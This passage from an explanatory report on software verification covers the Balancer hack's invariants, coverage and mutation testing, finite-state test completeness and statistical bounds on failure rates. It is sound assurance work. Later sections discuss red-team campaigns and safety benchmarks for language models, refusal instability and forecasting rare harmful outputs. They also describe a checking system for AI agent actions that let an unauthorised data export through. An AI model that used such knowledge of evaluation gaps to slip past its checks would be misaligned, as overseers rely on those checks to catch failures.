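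Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) describes how the firm reported the rounding problem in a related type of pool in October 2021, but couldn't tell whether it was exploitable and recorded its severity as "undetermined". The firm recommended extensive randomised testing of the direction of rounding in every calculation. In September 2022 it reviewed the type of pool that the attackers later drained, but the mathematical library was outside the agreed scope.

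A third firm, Certora, used automated proof on those pools in 2022. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) reports that the contracts were correct "with respect to the formal rules" that the two companies had written. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) lists two properties that the firm had proved:

- users' shares never add up to more than the total number of shares;
- the pool never creates new shares without a corresponding increase in its assets.

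Both properties can hold while the pool loses money. Suppose a pool has 100 shares and assets worth 1,000 euros, so each share is worth 10 euros. Mispriced trades then remove 100 euros. There are still 100 shares and nobody has created any more, so the pool satisfies both properties, but each share is now worth 9 euros.

In hindsight, Certora names two further properties that would have caught the fault. A trader who exchanges one token for another and back should never end up with more than they started with, and no user's operation should reduce the value of a share. Both are compound invariants, because the first combines two trades and the second relates the pool's assets to the number of shares. The share rule also allows no tolerance, so if no single operation can reduce a share's value, no sequence of them can.

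Even with these rules written down, the proofs might have missed the fault. Certora says it had simplified the pool's mathematical functions to make the proofs manageable, and that this can hide small rounding errors that accumulate. The share rule could therefore have held for the simplified functions but not for the real contract. The calculations in Balancer's next version, which did not have the fault, were still too complex for a complete proof, so Certora proved the round-trip rule for simplified pools and added ordinary tests.

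Trail of Bits concludes that the usual rule, "rounding must favor the protocol", is not enough for sequences of operations. But according to Certora's analysis, the faulty calculation broke even that rule. Applying the rule to every calculation would have flagged the fault, but the developers knowingly made an exception because they judged the loss from one operation too small to matter. They needed a bound on the loss from a whole sequence, including sequences that shrink the pool first.

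Balancer has not recovered commercially. In September 2026, the head of Balancer Labs proposed winding the exchange down, according to *DeFi stalwart Balancer mulls shutdown after $130M hack* (Harrison, 2026).

### Enforced and declared invariants

Certora checked its two properties against the contracts, though in simplified form. An invariant in a design document, by contrast, may not be implemented in code. Dong and Chen state eight invariants for their auditing system and grade their own software against each one. They call an invariant "enforced" if the software refuses actions that would break it.

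| Invariant | Status in the software |
|---|---|
| A report that cites no rules can never pass the work | Enforced |
| No model can overrule a failed script | Enforced |
| Revision stops after a fixed number of rounds | Enforced |
| Advisory findings never block work, and only escalations interrupt a person | Enforced |
| The auditor comes from a different model family than the author | Checked against a configuration file in which the operator declares the vendors |
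| The full history of supervision is on record | Partial: the software keeps the reports but not the raw exchanges with the models |
| Every verdict is tied to the exact work, rules and versions | The software issues and checks receipts, but without the raw exchanges |
| Nothing proceeds without a valid audit | The software checks this, but the operator must switch on the repository setting that makes a refusal binding |

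A user of the system probably wants a compound guarantee, such as "no work proceeds until a model from another company has audited it under these rules". Suppose the operator declares the wrong vendor, and both models come from the same company. The receipt records the declared vendor, the verifier finds that all the entries match, and the work proceeds. Every programmed check has passed, but the guarantee is false. However well the system enforces the other conditions, the guarantee can still fail if one condition rests on a declaration.

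Similarly, if the repository setting is off, the system can report that work is blocked while anyone with access can still merge it. Dong and Chen recommend reading the setting from the platform rather than relying on the deployment plan.

Even an enforced invariant may apply only on some paths through the software. At one stage, the main process in Dong and Chen's system never called the program that verifies receipts, so that program could have passed its own tests while protecting nothing. They report that they have fixed this. They also ran a trial with 43 planted defects, using the auditors separately from the full system. The program that ran the trial did not record which version of the rulebook was in force, so the trial's output broke the rule that every report must identify that version. One of the AI auditors pointed this out.

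The developers assigned the grades in the table themselves, although they revised their software after AI models from another vendor reviewed it. An outsider can check the entries marked "enforced" by attempting the forbidden action on the installed system. For example, they can submit a report that cites no rules and see whether the work goes ahead.

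## Test coverage, and when a finite suite is complete

Both a list of invariants and a test suite can omit something important. To look for such gaps, testers measure coverage, the share of items on a list that the tests exercised. The list may contain the requirements in the specification, the lines of the program or the outcomes of its decision points. Coverage of 100 per cent means the tests exercised everything on the list, so its value depends on what the list contains.

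### What each measure counts

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide for aviation software, defines the usual measures of test coverage. A condition is a yes-or-no check that contains no smaller one, such as "the approval is less than 24 hours old". A decision is the whole expression made up of conditions, such as the payment gateway's five rules joined by "and".

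| Measure | What the tests must do for 100 per cent |
|---|---|
| Requirement coverage | Test every requirement in the specification |
| Line (statement) coverage | Run every line of the program |
| Branch (decision) coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false |
| Condition coverage | Make every condition come out both true and false |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Do both of these, and show that each condition can change the decision by itself |
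| Multiple condition coverage | Try every combination of conditions |

Poor tests can easily reach full branch coverage or full condition coverage. If the gate is a single decision, two tests cover both branches, one with a valid payment that the gate allows and one with a request that it refuses because the requester lacks the right role. A gate that checks only the role would pass both tests. Two tests also give full condition coverage, one in which all five conditions hold and one in which all five fail. A gate that pays when any one condition holds would pass both of these.

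The aviation standard DO-178B requires more test coverage for more critical software. The three most critical levels require line coverage, the top two also require branch coverage, and the top level also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

### Six tests for five conditions

For conditions with "and" between them, MC/DC requires one test in which they all hold, and one more for each condition in which it alone fails. The gateway therefore needs six tests:

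| Test | Role | Other approver | Under 24 hours | Same payee and amount | Within limit | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Release |
| 2 | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refusal |
| 3 | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refusal |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes | Refusal |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | Refusal |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Refusal |

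MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests for n conditions, while testing every combination needs 2<sup>n</sup>. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of about 20,000 logical expressions from five airborne systems, in which two expressions had 36 conditions or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years at 100 tests a second.

The gateway has only 32 combinations, and its owners have good reason to test them all. At least two conditions fail in each of the 26 that MC/DC leaves out. Suppose the gateway starts with the answer "release" and a programming mistake makes it reverse its answer at each failed condition instead of setting it to "refuse". One failure gives a refusal, as it should, but a second turns the answer back to "release". This gateway passes all six tests, yet it would pay in 15 of the 31 forbidden combinations, including an old approval for the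 wrong amount.

Test 3 is also hard to set up, because condition 2 has to fail alone. If nobody has approved the payment, there is no approval whose age or amount the gate could check, so conditions 3 and 4 fail too. Rao therefore has to approve her own request, and the gateway may not let her record such an approval. *EQ-Robin* (2025) describes a six-test suite for another decision with five conditions, where losing one test because it can't be run removes the only evidence that one of the conditions matters. The paper proposes generating several minimal suites, so that testers can switch to one they can run. That doesn't help with a plain "and", where a condition can change the outcome only when all the others hold, so the six tests above are the only minimal suite. If the gateway blocks Rao's approval, the tester would have to bypass the approval screen and call the gate directly.

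MC/DC also doesn't check where a limit lies. Approvals five minutes and five weeks old make condition 3 true once and false once, but a gate with a limit of ten days instead of 24 hours would pass both tests. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing any comparison just below, exactly at and just above its limit. The gate should refuse when an approval is exactly 24 hours old, because the rule requires it to be less than 24 hours old.

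### A missing check has no line

Here is a version of the gateway with the edit fault, in which an approval survives a change to the amount:

```
release:
    if the requester may not request payments: refuse
    if nobody else has approved: refuse
    if the approval is 24 hours old or more: refuse
    if the day's total would pass 50,000 euros: refuse
    pay the current amount to the current payee

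edit:
    store the new payee and amount
```

Five release attempts, one for each of the four refusals and one for the payment, run every line of the first part. Editing one unapproved request runs every line of the second. Line and branch coverage are then 100 per cent, and so is MC/DC, because each decision has only one condition. But Rao can still change a request from 4,000 euros to 4,400 after Weiss has approved it, and the gateway will pay.

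A correct program would have a line that cancels the approval after an edit, or one that compares the payment with what Weiss approved. This program has neither, and a coverage tool can only count lines that exist. Requirement coverage would reveal the gap, because these tests cover only four of the specification's five conditions.

Aviation engineers write their tests from the requirements first, then measure how much of the code those tests reach. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that tests derived from the code can't reveal that the code fails to implement a requirement.

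Line coverage can help find unwanted ways of paying, but not refusals that nobody programmed. Suppose a programmer left in a line that pays without any checks if the requester is "migration". Tests written from the specification would never run that line, so it would show up as uncovered, and somebody would have to explain it.

Requirement coverage also misses any requirement that nobody wrote down. *Silent Success* (2026), a case study of a release gate that passed on checks it had never run, describes a more general form of this problem. The methods it surveys all judge a claim against a set of cases that somebody supplies, and none establishes that the set matches what the claim is about. In seven of the nine such failures it describes, a single query, command or comparison would have exposed the mistake.

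### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Tests can't find a fault in code they never run, so a suite with higher coverage ought to find more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) pointed out in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* that the evidence for this can be misleading, because larger suites usually have higher coverage and also more chances to find a fault. Coverage and the number of faults found can therefore rise together even if coverage itself makes little difference.

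Inozemtseva and Holmes built 31,000 test suites for five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines by drawing random subsets of the developers' own tests, 1,000 at each of several sizes per program. They then planted small faults in the programs and counted how many each suite caught. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was only low to moderate. The more demanding kinds of coverage predicted effectiveness no better than line coverage. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding poorly tested parts of a program but shouldn't be a quality target.

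Another study at the same conference seemed to contradict them. Gopinath and colleagues compared 250 Java projects, each with its own suite, and found a strong correlation between line coverage and planted faults caught. Holmes and Gopinath later tried to resolve the conflict with Chen and other colleagues in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (2020). They argue that researchers shouldn't hold the size of a suite fixed. Developers raise coverage by adding tests, and small suites with high coverage and large suites with low coverage are rare in practice, so random suites of equal size don't resemble the suites that teams write.

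This objection seems fair when a team is deciding whether to keep adding tests until it reaches high coverage. It is less persuasive when a buyer compares two finished suites of similar size, because the 2014 result still suggests that a difference of a few points in coverage means little.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the comparison in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, using about 101,000 tests written by 11 language models. Among suites from the same model, coverage predicted very little about how many planted faults a suite would catch. Models with higher average coverage, however, also tended to catch more faults on average. With ten tests per suite, the correlation between these averages was 0.78 for branch coverage. Unlike Inozemtseva and Holmes, they found little evidence that suite size explained the relationship.

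However, the encouraging results come from tests that a model wrote after reading correct code. Coverage was no longer a reliable guide when the code might already have contained the fault the tests were supposed to find. This second case applies to the owners of a gateway that never had an approval check.

### Deleting the checks

Mutation testing, which Ravi and Coblenz used to compare kinds of test, measures whether a suite would fail if the program were wrong. A mutant is a copy of the program that has been altered, for example by replacing "less than" with "at most". The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, not counting those that behave exactly like the original program.

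For a suite about refusals, the most informative change is to delete a check. Each deletion should make a particular test fail:

| Change to a correct gateway | Test that should now fail |
|---|---|
| Delete the role check | A request from someone without the role |
| Delete the check for another approver | Rao approves her own request |
| Delete the age check | Release after 24 hours and one minute |
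| Delete the comparison with the approved payment | Release after an edit |
| Compare the amount but not the payee | Release after an edit to the payee alone |
| Delete the daily limit | 2,001 euros when 48,000 have already left |
| Refuse everything | The permitted control |

A single permitted payment makes a correct gateway evaluate every check, but it kills none of the first six mutants, because a gateway with a missing check also pays it. Deleting checks also exposes masking. If the only test that edits the payment also waits 25 hours, the suite still passes without the comparison with the approved payment, because the delay alone gets the payment refused. Medda and Gong used a similar method on a larger scale, removing one component at a time from their dementia-care system.

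A mutant can survive even when no test is missing. A careful programmer might cancel the approval after each edit and also compare the amounts at release. Deleting either safeguard leaves the other in place, so no payment goes wrong and no test fails. The tester has to delete both to find out whether the suite covers the rule. Inozemtseva and Holmes couldn't inspect tens of thousands of mutants by hand, and no program can reliably recognise every harmless change. They therefore assumed that any mutant the developers' full suite missed was harmless. They excluded between 0.4 and 35 per cent of the mutants on this basis, depending on the program, and acknowledge that this tends to remove too many.

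Mutation tools also miss checks that nobody wrote, as line coverage does, because they can't delete code that doesn't exist. A tester can catch these omissions by working from the specification and, for each requirement, finding the code that enforces it, deleting that code and running the suite. In the faulty program above, no code enforces condition 4, so the tester would discover the fault before running any tests.

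Researchers disagree about whether planted faults are a good substitute for real ones in general. In *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied 357 real faults in five Java programs. As Chen and colleagues summarise the results, suites that caught more planted faults also tended to catch the real fault, and this relationship was stronger than the one for line coverage. Papadakis and colleagues (2018) found that it became weak or negligible once they held suite size fixed, which raises the dispute over size again. The disagreement matters less for the gateway's owners. Deleting the age check doesn't need to represent faults in general, because a gateway without an age check is itself one of the failures they want their tests to catch.

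### Trying every case

The gateway has only 32 combinations of conditions, so a suite can test them all. Correct answers to all 32 prove that this part of the gateway is right, provided that only the five conditions affect the answer. If the answer also depends on a count of earlier refusals, for example, passing the 32 tests in one order doesn't prove that the gateway would pass them in another.

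Wang's *Matoi* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports a larger exhaustive check. Matoi is a system that analyses what an AI agent's action would do and reuses the analysis later if nothing relevant has changed. To test the decision to reuse, Wang defined 16 states that differ in the workflow's path, the message size, the presence of an extra step and an irrelevant detail. Any of the 16 can come before the change and any can come after it, which gives 256 ordered pairs, and Wang checked them all. The system could reuse its analysis in 48 pairs, where the predicted effects were still right, and it declined to in the other 208.

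The tests cover every case within those 16 states. Wang doesn't present the 208 as prevented attacks, because declining to reuse an analysis only means doing it again. He also notes that the expected answers follow from rules he wrote himself, and that the two programs he compared share some code. The expected answers could therefore still be wrong, even though every input was tested.

Wang also ran a form of mutation testing on the records of these analyses. In 12 cases he deleted one dependency from a record, and in six he altered the list of predicted effects, for example by emptying it or changing a destination. The system refused all 18 damaged records. Wang rightly calls them conformance cases, "not 18 independent attacks". All 12 deletions come from a single workflow that he wrote, and comparing the record's dependencies with a freshly computed set can catch every one, so after the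 first refusal the other 11 add little evidence. Estimating a failure rate from the 18 cases would treat near-copies as separate trials.

An early model of Matoi gave the expected answer in all 35 of its main test cases but got a further case wrong. In that case, a hidden setting caused an unauthorised export of data, and the model let the action through because the setting wasn't on its list of dependencies. Wang reports this case separately and says that a "100% safe" headline must not hide it.

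A later experiment with real processes shows the same dependence on a list. In 135 runs, the system had working controls on every route through which a change could reach the data, and no unauthorised change occurred. In another 45 runs, the list of routes was declared complete but left out a program that wrote directly to the data. The system wrongly reported full coverage in all 45 runs, and 45 unauthorised changes went through.

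### The W-method

The gateway as a whole remembers earlier actions, and users can string actions together in infinitely many ways. Even so, a finite suite can sometimes cover every sequence. The best-known way to build one is the W-method, which M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow developed in the 1970s for finite state machines. Such a machine has a fixed list of states, and for each input its current state determines the output and the next state. If we leave out amounts and times, the gateway's specification is a machine with three states and four inputs:

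| State | Request | Approve | Edit | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Accept, go to Waiting | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Waiting | Refuse | Accept, go to Approved | Accept | Refuse |
| Approved | Refuse | Refuse | Accept, go to Waiting | Pay, go to Empty |

In this model, the edit fault is one wrong step, in which the gateway stays in Approved after an edit instead of going to Waiting. The gateway replies correctly to the edit itself, so only a later action can expose the fault. It would then wrongly refuse a new approval or wrongly pay on a release.

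Let n be the number of states in the specification, k the number of inputs, and m the largest number of states that the real gateway might have. As *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) sets out, each test in the suite joins three parts:

- a short route to one of the specification's states, here "nothing", "request" or "request, approve";
- any sequence of up to m − n + 1 further inputs;
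- an input sequence from a set that tells the states apart, here "edit" or "release".

"Edit" and "release" are enough for the last part because a correct gateway refuses an edit only in the Empty state and pays on release only in the Approved state.

If m is also 3, the middle part is at most one input long. Three routes, four inputs and two endings make 24 sequences, but four of these are the beginnings of longer ones, so 20 tests remain. One of them, "request, approve, edit, release", exposes the edit fault.

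The guarantee is much stronger than for ordinary tests. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) states that, when m equals n, any implementation that passes the suite and has no more states than the specification gives the same outputs as the specification on all infinitely many input sequences. In Tretmans's terms, the suite is both sound and exhaustive, but only for machines within the limit on states.

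The proof works because a sequence is right if every step in it is right. The routes and endings first show that the gateway has at least n states that behave differently. If it has at most m in total, the tester can reach every remaining state with at most m − n further inputs. One more input then tries each step out of each state, and the endings check where that step led.

The cost rises quickly with m. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the number of tests grows in proportion to at most n² · k<sup>m−n+1</sup>. For the gateway, with n = 3 and k = 4, the formula gives these values:

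| Most states the real gateway may have (m) | n² · k<sup>m−n+1</sup> |
|---|---|
| 3 | 36 |
| 5 | 576 |
| 6 | 2,304 |
| 10 | 589,824 |
| 12 | 9,437,184 |
| 24 | About 158 trillion |

These figures show the rate of growth rather than exact counts. The suite for m = 3 had 20 tests, for instance, not 36.

Owners who care about only one rule can use fewer tests. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) gives an example in which n and m are both 3. Four tests are enough to prove that an implementation meets a particular requirement. A fifth test, from the suite for full equivalence, shows that the same implementation departs from the specification in another way. A company might likewise want proof that its gateway never pays without approval, but not mind if it sometimes words a refusal wrongly.

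### Why nobody can test m from outside

Suppose the gateway contains a forgotten override. If Rao asks for release of an unapproved payment and the gateway refuses three times in a row, it treats her fourth attempt as a manual instruction and pays. The gateway has to count its refusals to do this, so it has six states instead of three. It still passes all 20 tests, because none of them includes more than two release requests in a row.

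A suite for m = 6 would catch this override, but not one that triggers only on the fortieth attempt. Every finite suite has a longest test, and a gateway could behave correctly for longer than that before doing anything wrong. Passing the suite therefore can't show that m, the assumed limit on the gateway's internal states, was large enough. Support for that assumption has to come from outside these tests.

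The assumption is also hard to meet for ordinary software. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) notes that testers who can't see inside a system usually have no sensible way to limit m to a small number, since each extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. Three such variables can turn 3 states into 24, and at a thousand tests a second, the suite for 24 states would take about 5,000 years. The real gateway also stores the day's total, which alone can take about five million values if it counts cents up to 50,000 euros.

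The same paper suggests replacing the limit on states with the assumption that a few further inputs after one of the known routes can reach any state of the real system. This allows many more extra states, and the paper shows that some existing methods already produce suites that are complete under this assumption, though three well-known ones don't always. If "a few" means three, the override on the fourth attempt would satisfy the assumption but the one on the fortieth would not. A tester outside the gateway still couldn't tell which override the gateway had.

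A tester who can read the source code can list everything the program stores and work out a limit on m, or ask the developers to move the approval logic into a component with only a few states. The tester also has to check that the four inputs fairly represent what users do. If every "edit" in the suite changes 4,000 euros to 4,400, the guarantee covers only sequences with that edit. A gateway that keeps the approval when the new amount is exactly 10,000 euros would pass the suite, and the tester could discover that exception only by reading the code.

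## What a run of passed tests says about the failure rate

A tester who can't see inside the payment gateway can't prove that it has no hidden override. But its owners might accept the weaker claim that it seldom breaks a rule in use, and the tester can use random tests to estimate how often it does.

The failure rate depends on the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in use. For the gateway, the profile covers which payments staff request, for what amounts, and how often somebody edits a request or asks for release too late. The failure probability p is the chance that the system breaks a rule on one use picked at random from this distribution.

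### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws N uses from the operational profile, each independently of the others, and the gateway handles them all correctly. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. If p were large, a clean run would be a remarkable coincidence, so statisticians usually rule out any p that would produce one less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value left satisfies

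(1 − p)<sup>N</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/N</sup> ≈ 3/N

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a company laboratory, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For a different confidence level, only the 0.05 changes. *CORE-RL* (2026), for example, calculates that about 45 clean runs show with 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 5 per cent.

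By this rule, 10,000 passes put an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. A service with a million uses a day could therefore pass all 10,000 tests and still fail 300 times a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't show that. The tester would need three million passes to lower the bound to one failure a day.

Kaur also calculates how often a system with a known failure rate would pass every test. Two of the sizes below, 520 and 2,100, come from published test sets for language models.

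| True failure rate | Clean run of 520 | Clean run of 2,100 | Clean run of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

A run of 520 tests without a failure is good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100 but almost none against a rate of 1 in 10,000. Kaur concludes that safety benchmarks are informative about common failures, and objects to the view that they are close to worthless.

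For rules about refusal, the failure rate per use can be much lower than the failure rate per improper request. If one request in a thousand is improper, 10,000 requests from the operational profile include only about ten that the gateway should refuse. If it refuses all ten, the upper bound on the chance of a wrong payment is 26 per cent per improper request. The bound of 3 in 10,000 per use is still correct, but mostly because improper requests are rare. Owners who want to know how well the gateway refuses have to sample improper requests separately, and their logs may hold few examples.

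### Even odds for the next 10,000

A Bayesian calculation gives the probability that the gateway will work tomorrow, which the rule of three doesn't. Littlewood and Strigini preferred the Bayesian approach in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). It starts from a prior, which is how plausible each value of p seemed before the tests, and updates it with the results.

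A uniform prior treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After t passes and no failures, the chance of n further successes is then

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (1 − p)<sup>t+n</sup> dp ÷ ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (1 − p)<sup>t</sup> dp = (t + 1)/(t + n + 1)

Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of passing one further trial after t passes at (t + 1)/(t + 2), and give a similar formula for systems that run continuously. After 10,000 passes, the chance of surviving the next 10,000 uses is 10,001/20,001, or about half. The chance of surviving a million uses, which the large service handles in a day, is about 1 per cent.

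A uniform prior gives even a carefully built gateway only a 50 per cent chance of handling its first request correctly, which its owner might consider too pessimistic. A more confident prior gives better odds, but then much of the confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and has run for a thousand. In one of their examples, an observer who concludes that it meets the requirement must have given it a 46 per cent chance of lasting a million hours before the test began, because the thousand hours raised that chance only to 50 per cent.

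The developers' record does little to justify a strong prior. If a method has produced ten good systems out of ten, the same formula gives a probability of 11/12 that the next one will be good. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

### Very low failure rates

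In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software such as aircraft controls. They required at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, which means an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure would still be a poor basis for an estimate.

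Finding and repairing faults during testing doesn't help enough. Reliability growth models use the record of past repairs to predict the next failure rate. When Butler and Finelli applied one to an experimental program, it predicted that developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and that the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

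Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.32 years. They add that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that somebody must check each answer.

The gateway handles few payments, and its reliability requirement is modest. Suppose staff release 200 payments a day, and the owners will accept one forbidden payment in ten years. That is one in 730,000 payments. Supporting that rate takes about 2.2 million tests without a failure, or two and a half days of testing at a tenth of a second each. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical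 in every case. For much business software, then, running enough tests is feasible, but making them satisfy the assumptions behind the calculation is harder.

When the required failure rate is too low to demonstrate by testing, Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the rest of the system so that it doesn't depend on the software achieving that rate. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which no safety-critical software could be credited with a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands, which about 30,000 tests without a failure would support. Similarly, the gateway's owners could ask their bank to enforce its own daily limit.

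### Whether the tests are a sample

Both calculations assume that the tests are independent draws from the operational profile, that p stays constant, and that the oracle detects every failure. If the oracle detects only one failure in ten, the bound on the actual failure rate is ten times higher.

SAGE-Fin refused all 587 forbidden cases in its developers' catalogue, but this doesn't bound its failure rate at 3/587, or about 0.5 per cent, because people wrote the cases instead of drawing them at random from the inputs it receives in use. Kaur explains that the faults might all lie among inputs that are rare in the tests but common in use. For example, any number of tests in euros would not reveal that a gateway fails on every payment in Swiss francs.

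Kaur also compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. Measured by shared words, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

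A generator draws inputs at random, so the rule of three applies to them, but it bounds the failure rate only for the generator's mix of inputs. The edit fault at exactly 10,000 euros seldom shows up when the generator draws amounts evenly, but staff may type that figure every day if the company has a standard contract at that price.

Independence can fail even when the inputs look varied. Running the same request 10,000 times through a gate that always answers alike is really one test. Many benchmark prompts are paraphrases of one another, which is a milder form of the same problem. The usual correction divides the number of tests by

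1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts in each group of paraphrases, and ρ measures how strongly results within a group agree, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With groups of ten and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the groups for an exact bound.

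Language models complicate this further because they may refuse a request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that a single run matched the majority result only 92.5 per cent of the time. A tester therefore has to say whether the failure rate is per prompt or per response. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which matters more to users because they receive individual responses.

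Finally, changing the system can change p. If developers repaired the gateway after 8,000 of the 10,000 tests, only the last 2,000 passes would count towards the bound on the new version's failure rate, which would be 3 in 2,000. Littlewood and Strigini warn against assuming that a repair does no harm, because a bad repair can make the software worse by any amount.

### When an opponent chooses the inputs

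An honest clerk seldom asks four times in a row for a payment nobody has approved, so tests drawn from ordinary use may never trigger the hidden override on the fourth attempt. A dishonest clerk who keeps pressing the button will find it within a minute and can then use it every day. Even if the failure probability is tiny under honest use, it doesn't apply to this clerk's requests.

Even an opponent who guesses blindly benefits from repeated attempts. If each improper request has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one payment. Locking an account after a few refusals helps against an opponent who guesses, but not against one who has read the source code and needs only one attempt.

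The owners could instead hire people to attack the gateway. If the attackers fail, how much does that show? Kaur's answer depends on two numbers: how often such attackers succeed against a faulty system (q<sub>1</sub>), and how often they appear to succeed against an acceptable one (q<sub>0</sub>). A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is faulty by

(1 − q<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − q<sub>0</sub>)

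With q<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 and q<sub>0</sub> = 0.1, the factor is 1/9. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts to provide as much evidence about whether the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that. If q<sub>0</sub> is 0.85 instead, the factor is only 2/3. These rates are illustrative, not measured.

To measure q<sub>1</sub>, the owners could give the attackers several copies of the gateway with planted faults and count how many they break. Kaur says that AI laboratories routinely build comparable test models but almost never publish the resulting rate. A team that finds nine in ten planted faults may do worse against a kind of fault nobody thought to plant. A campaign counts as one trial, however many requests it contains, because an attacker chooses each request based on earlier replies.

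### Behaviours seen exactly once

The rule of three uses only the number of tests. Testers usually also know what the system did in each one, and a method that ecologists use for undiscovered species can extract more from that record. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will show something new is

(number of behaviours seen exactly once) ÷ (number of runs)

This is because the behaviour of a run set aside at random is new compared with the remaining runs only if it occurred exactly once in the full record. The share of runs whose behaviour occurred exactly once therefore estimates how often one more run would show a new behaviour.

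Böhme applied this to software in *STADS* (2018), where a "species" can be a path through the program. In an example from fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs, the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was 7 in a million after twelve hours and 0.8 in a million after a day. At that point, the tester could expect to need more than a million more inputs to find a new path. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that when no error has appeared, the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next generated input exposes one.

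Suppose the gateway handles 10,000 generated sequences without breaking a rule, and 120 patterns of behaviour appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next sequence shows a new pattern is 1.2 per cent. Most new patterns will be harmless, so 1.2 per cent is a looser bound on the failure rate than the 0.03 per cent from the rule of three. But the tester can see from it that the generator is still triggering new behaviour, which the count of passes alone does not show.

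The bound covers a failure only if the failure would count as a new behaviour. If the tester records just the gateway's replies, "request, edit, approve, release" gives three acceptances and a payment. With the edit fault, "request, approve, edit, release" gives the same four replies, so a tester who had already seen them would not count this forbidden payment as new. Recording the actions along with the replies distinguishes the two sequences. The estimate also describes the generator's inputs rather than those of users or attackers, and an estimate of zero doesn't prove that nothing remains to be found.

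### Forecasting rare failures of language models

A conventional gate either pays or refuses, so a passed test seldom shows how close the gate came to failing. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, including ones it has never given in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, used these probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures too rare to appear in the tests.

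They first measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be far below 1 per cent for a query that the model nearly always refuses. They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. Next they take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extending the line shows what score to expect from the worst query in a much larger set. An invented example gives an idea of the pattern:

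| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

The exponent halves at each step, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1. A tester who sampled one response to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures, but the trend already points to failures at 100,000.

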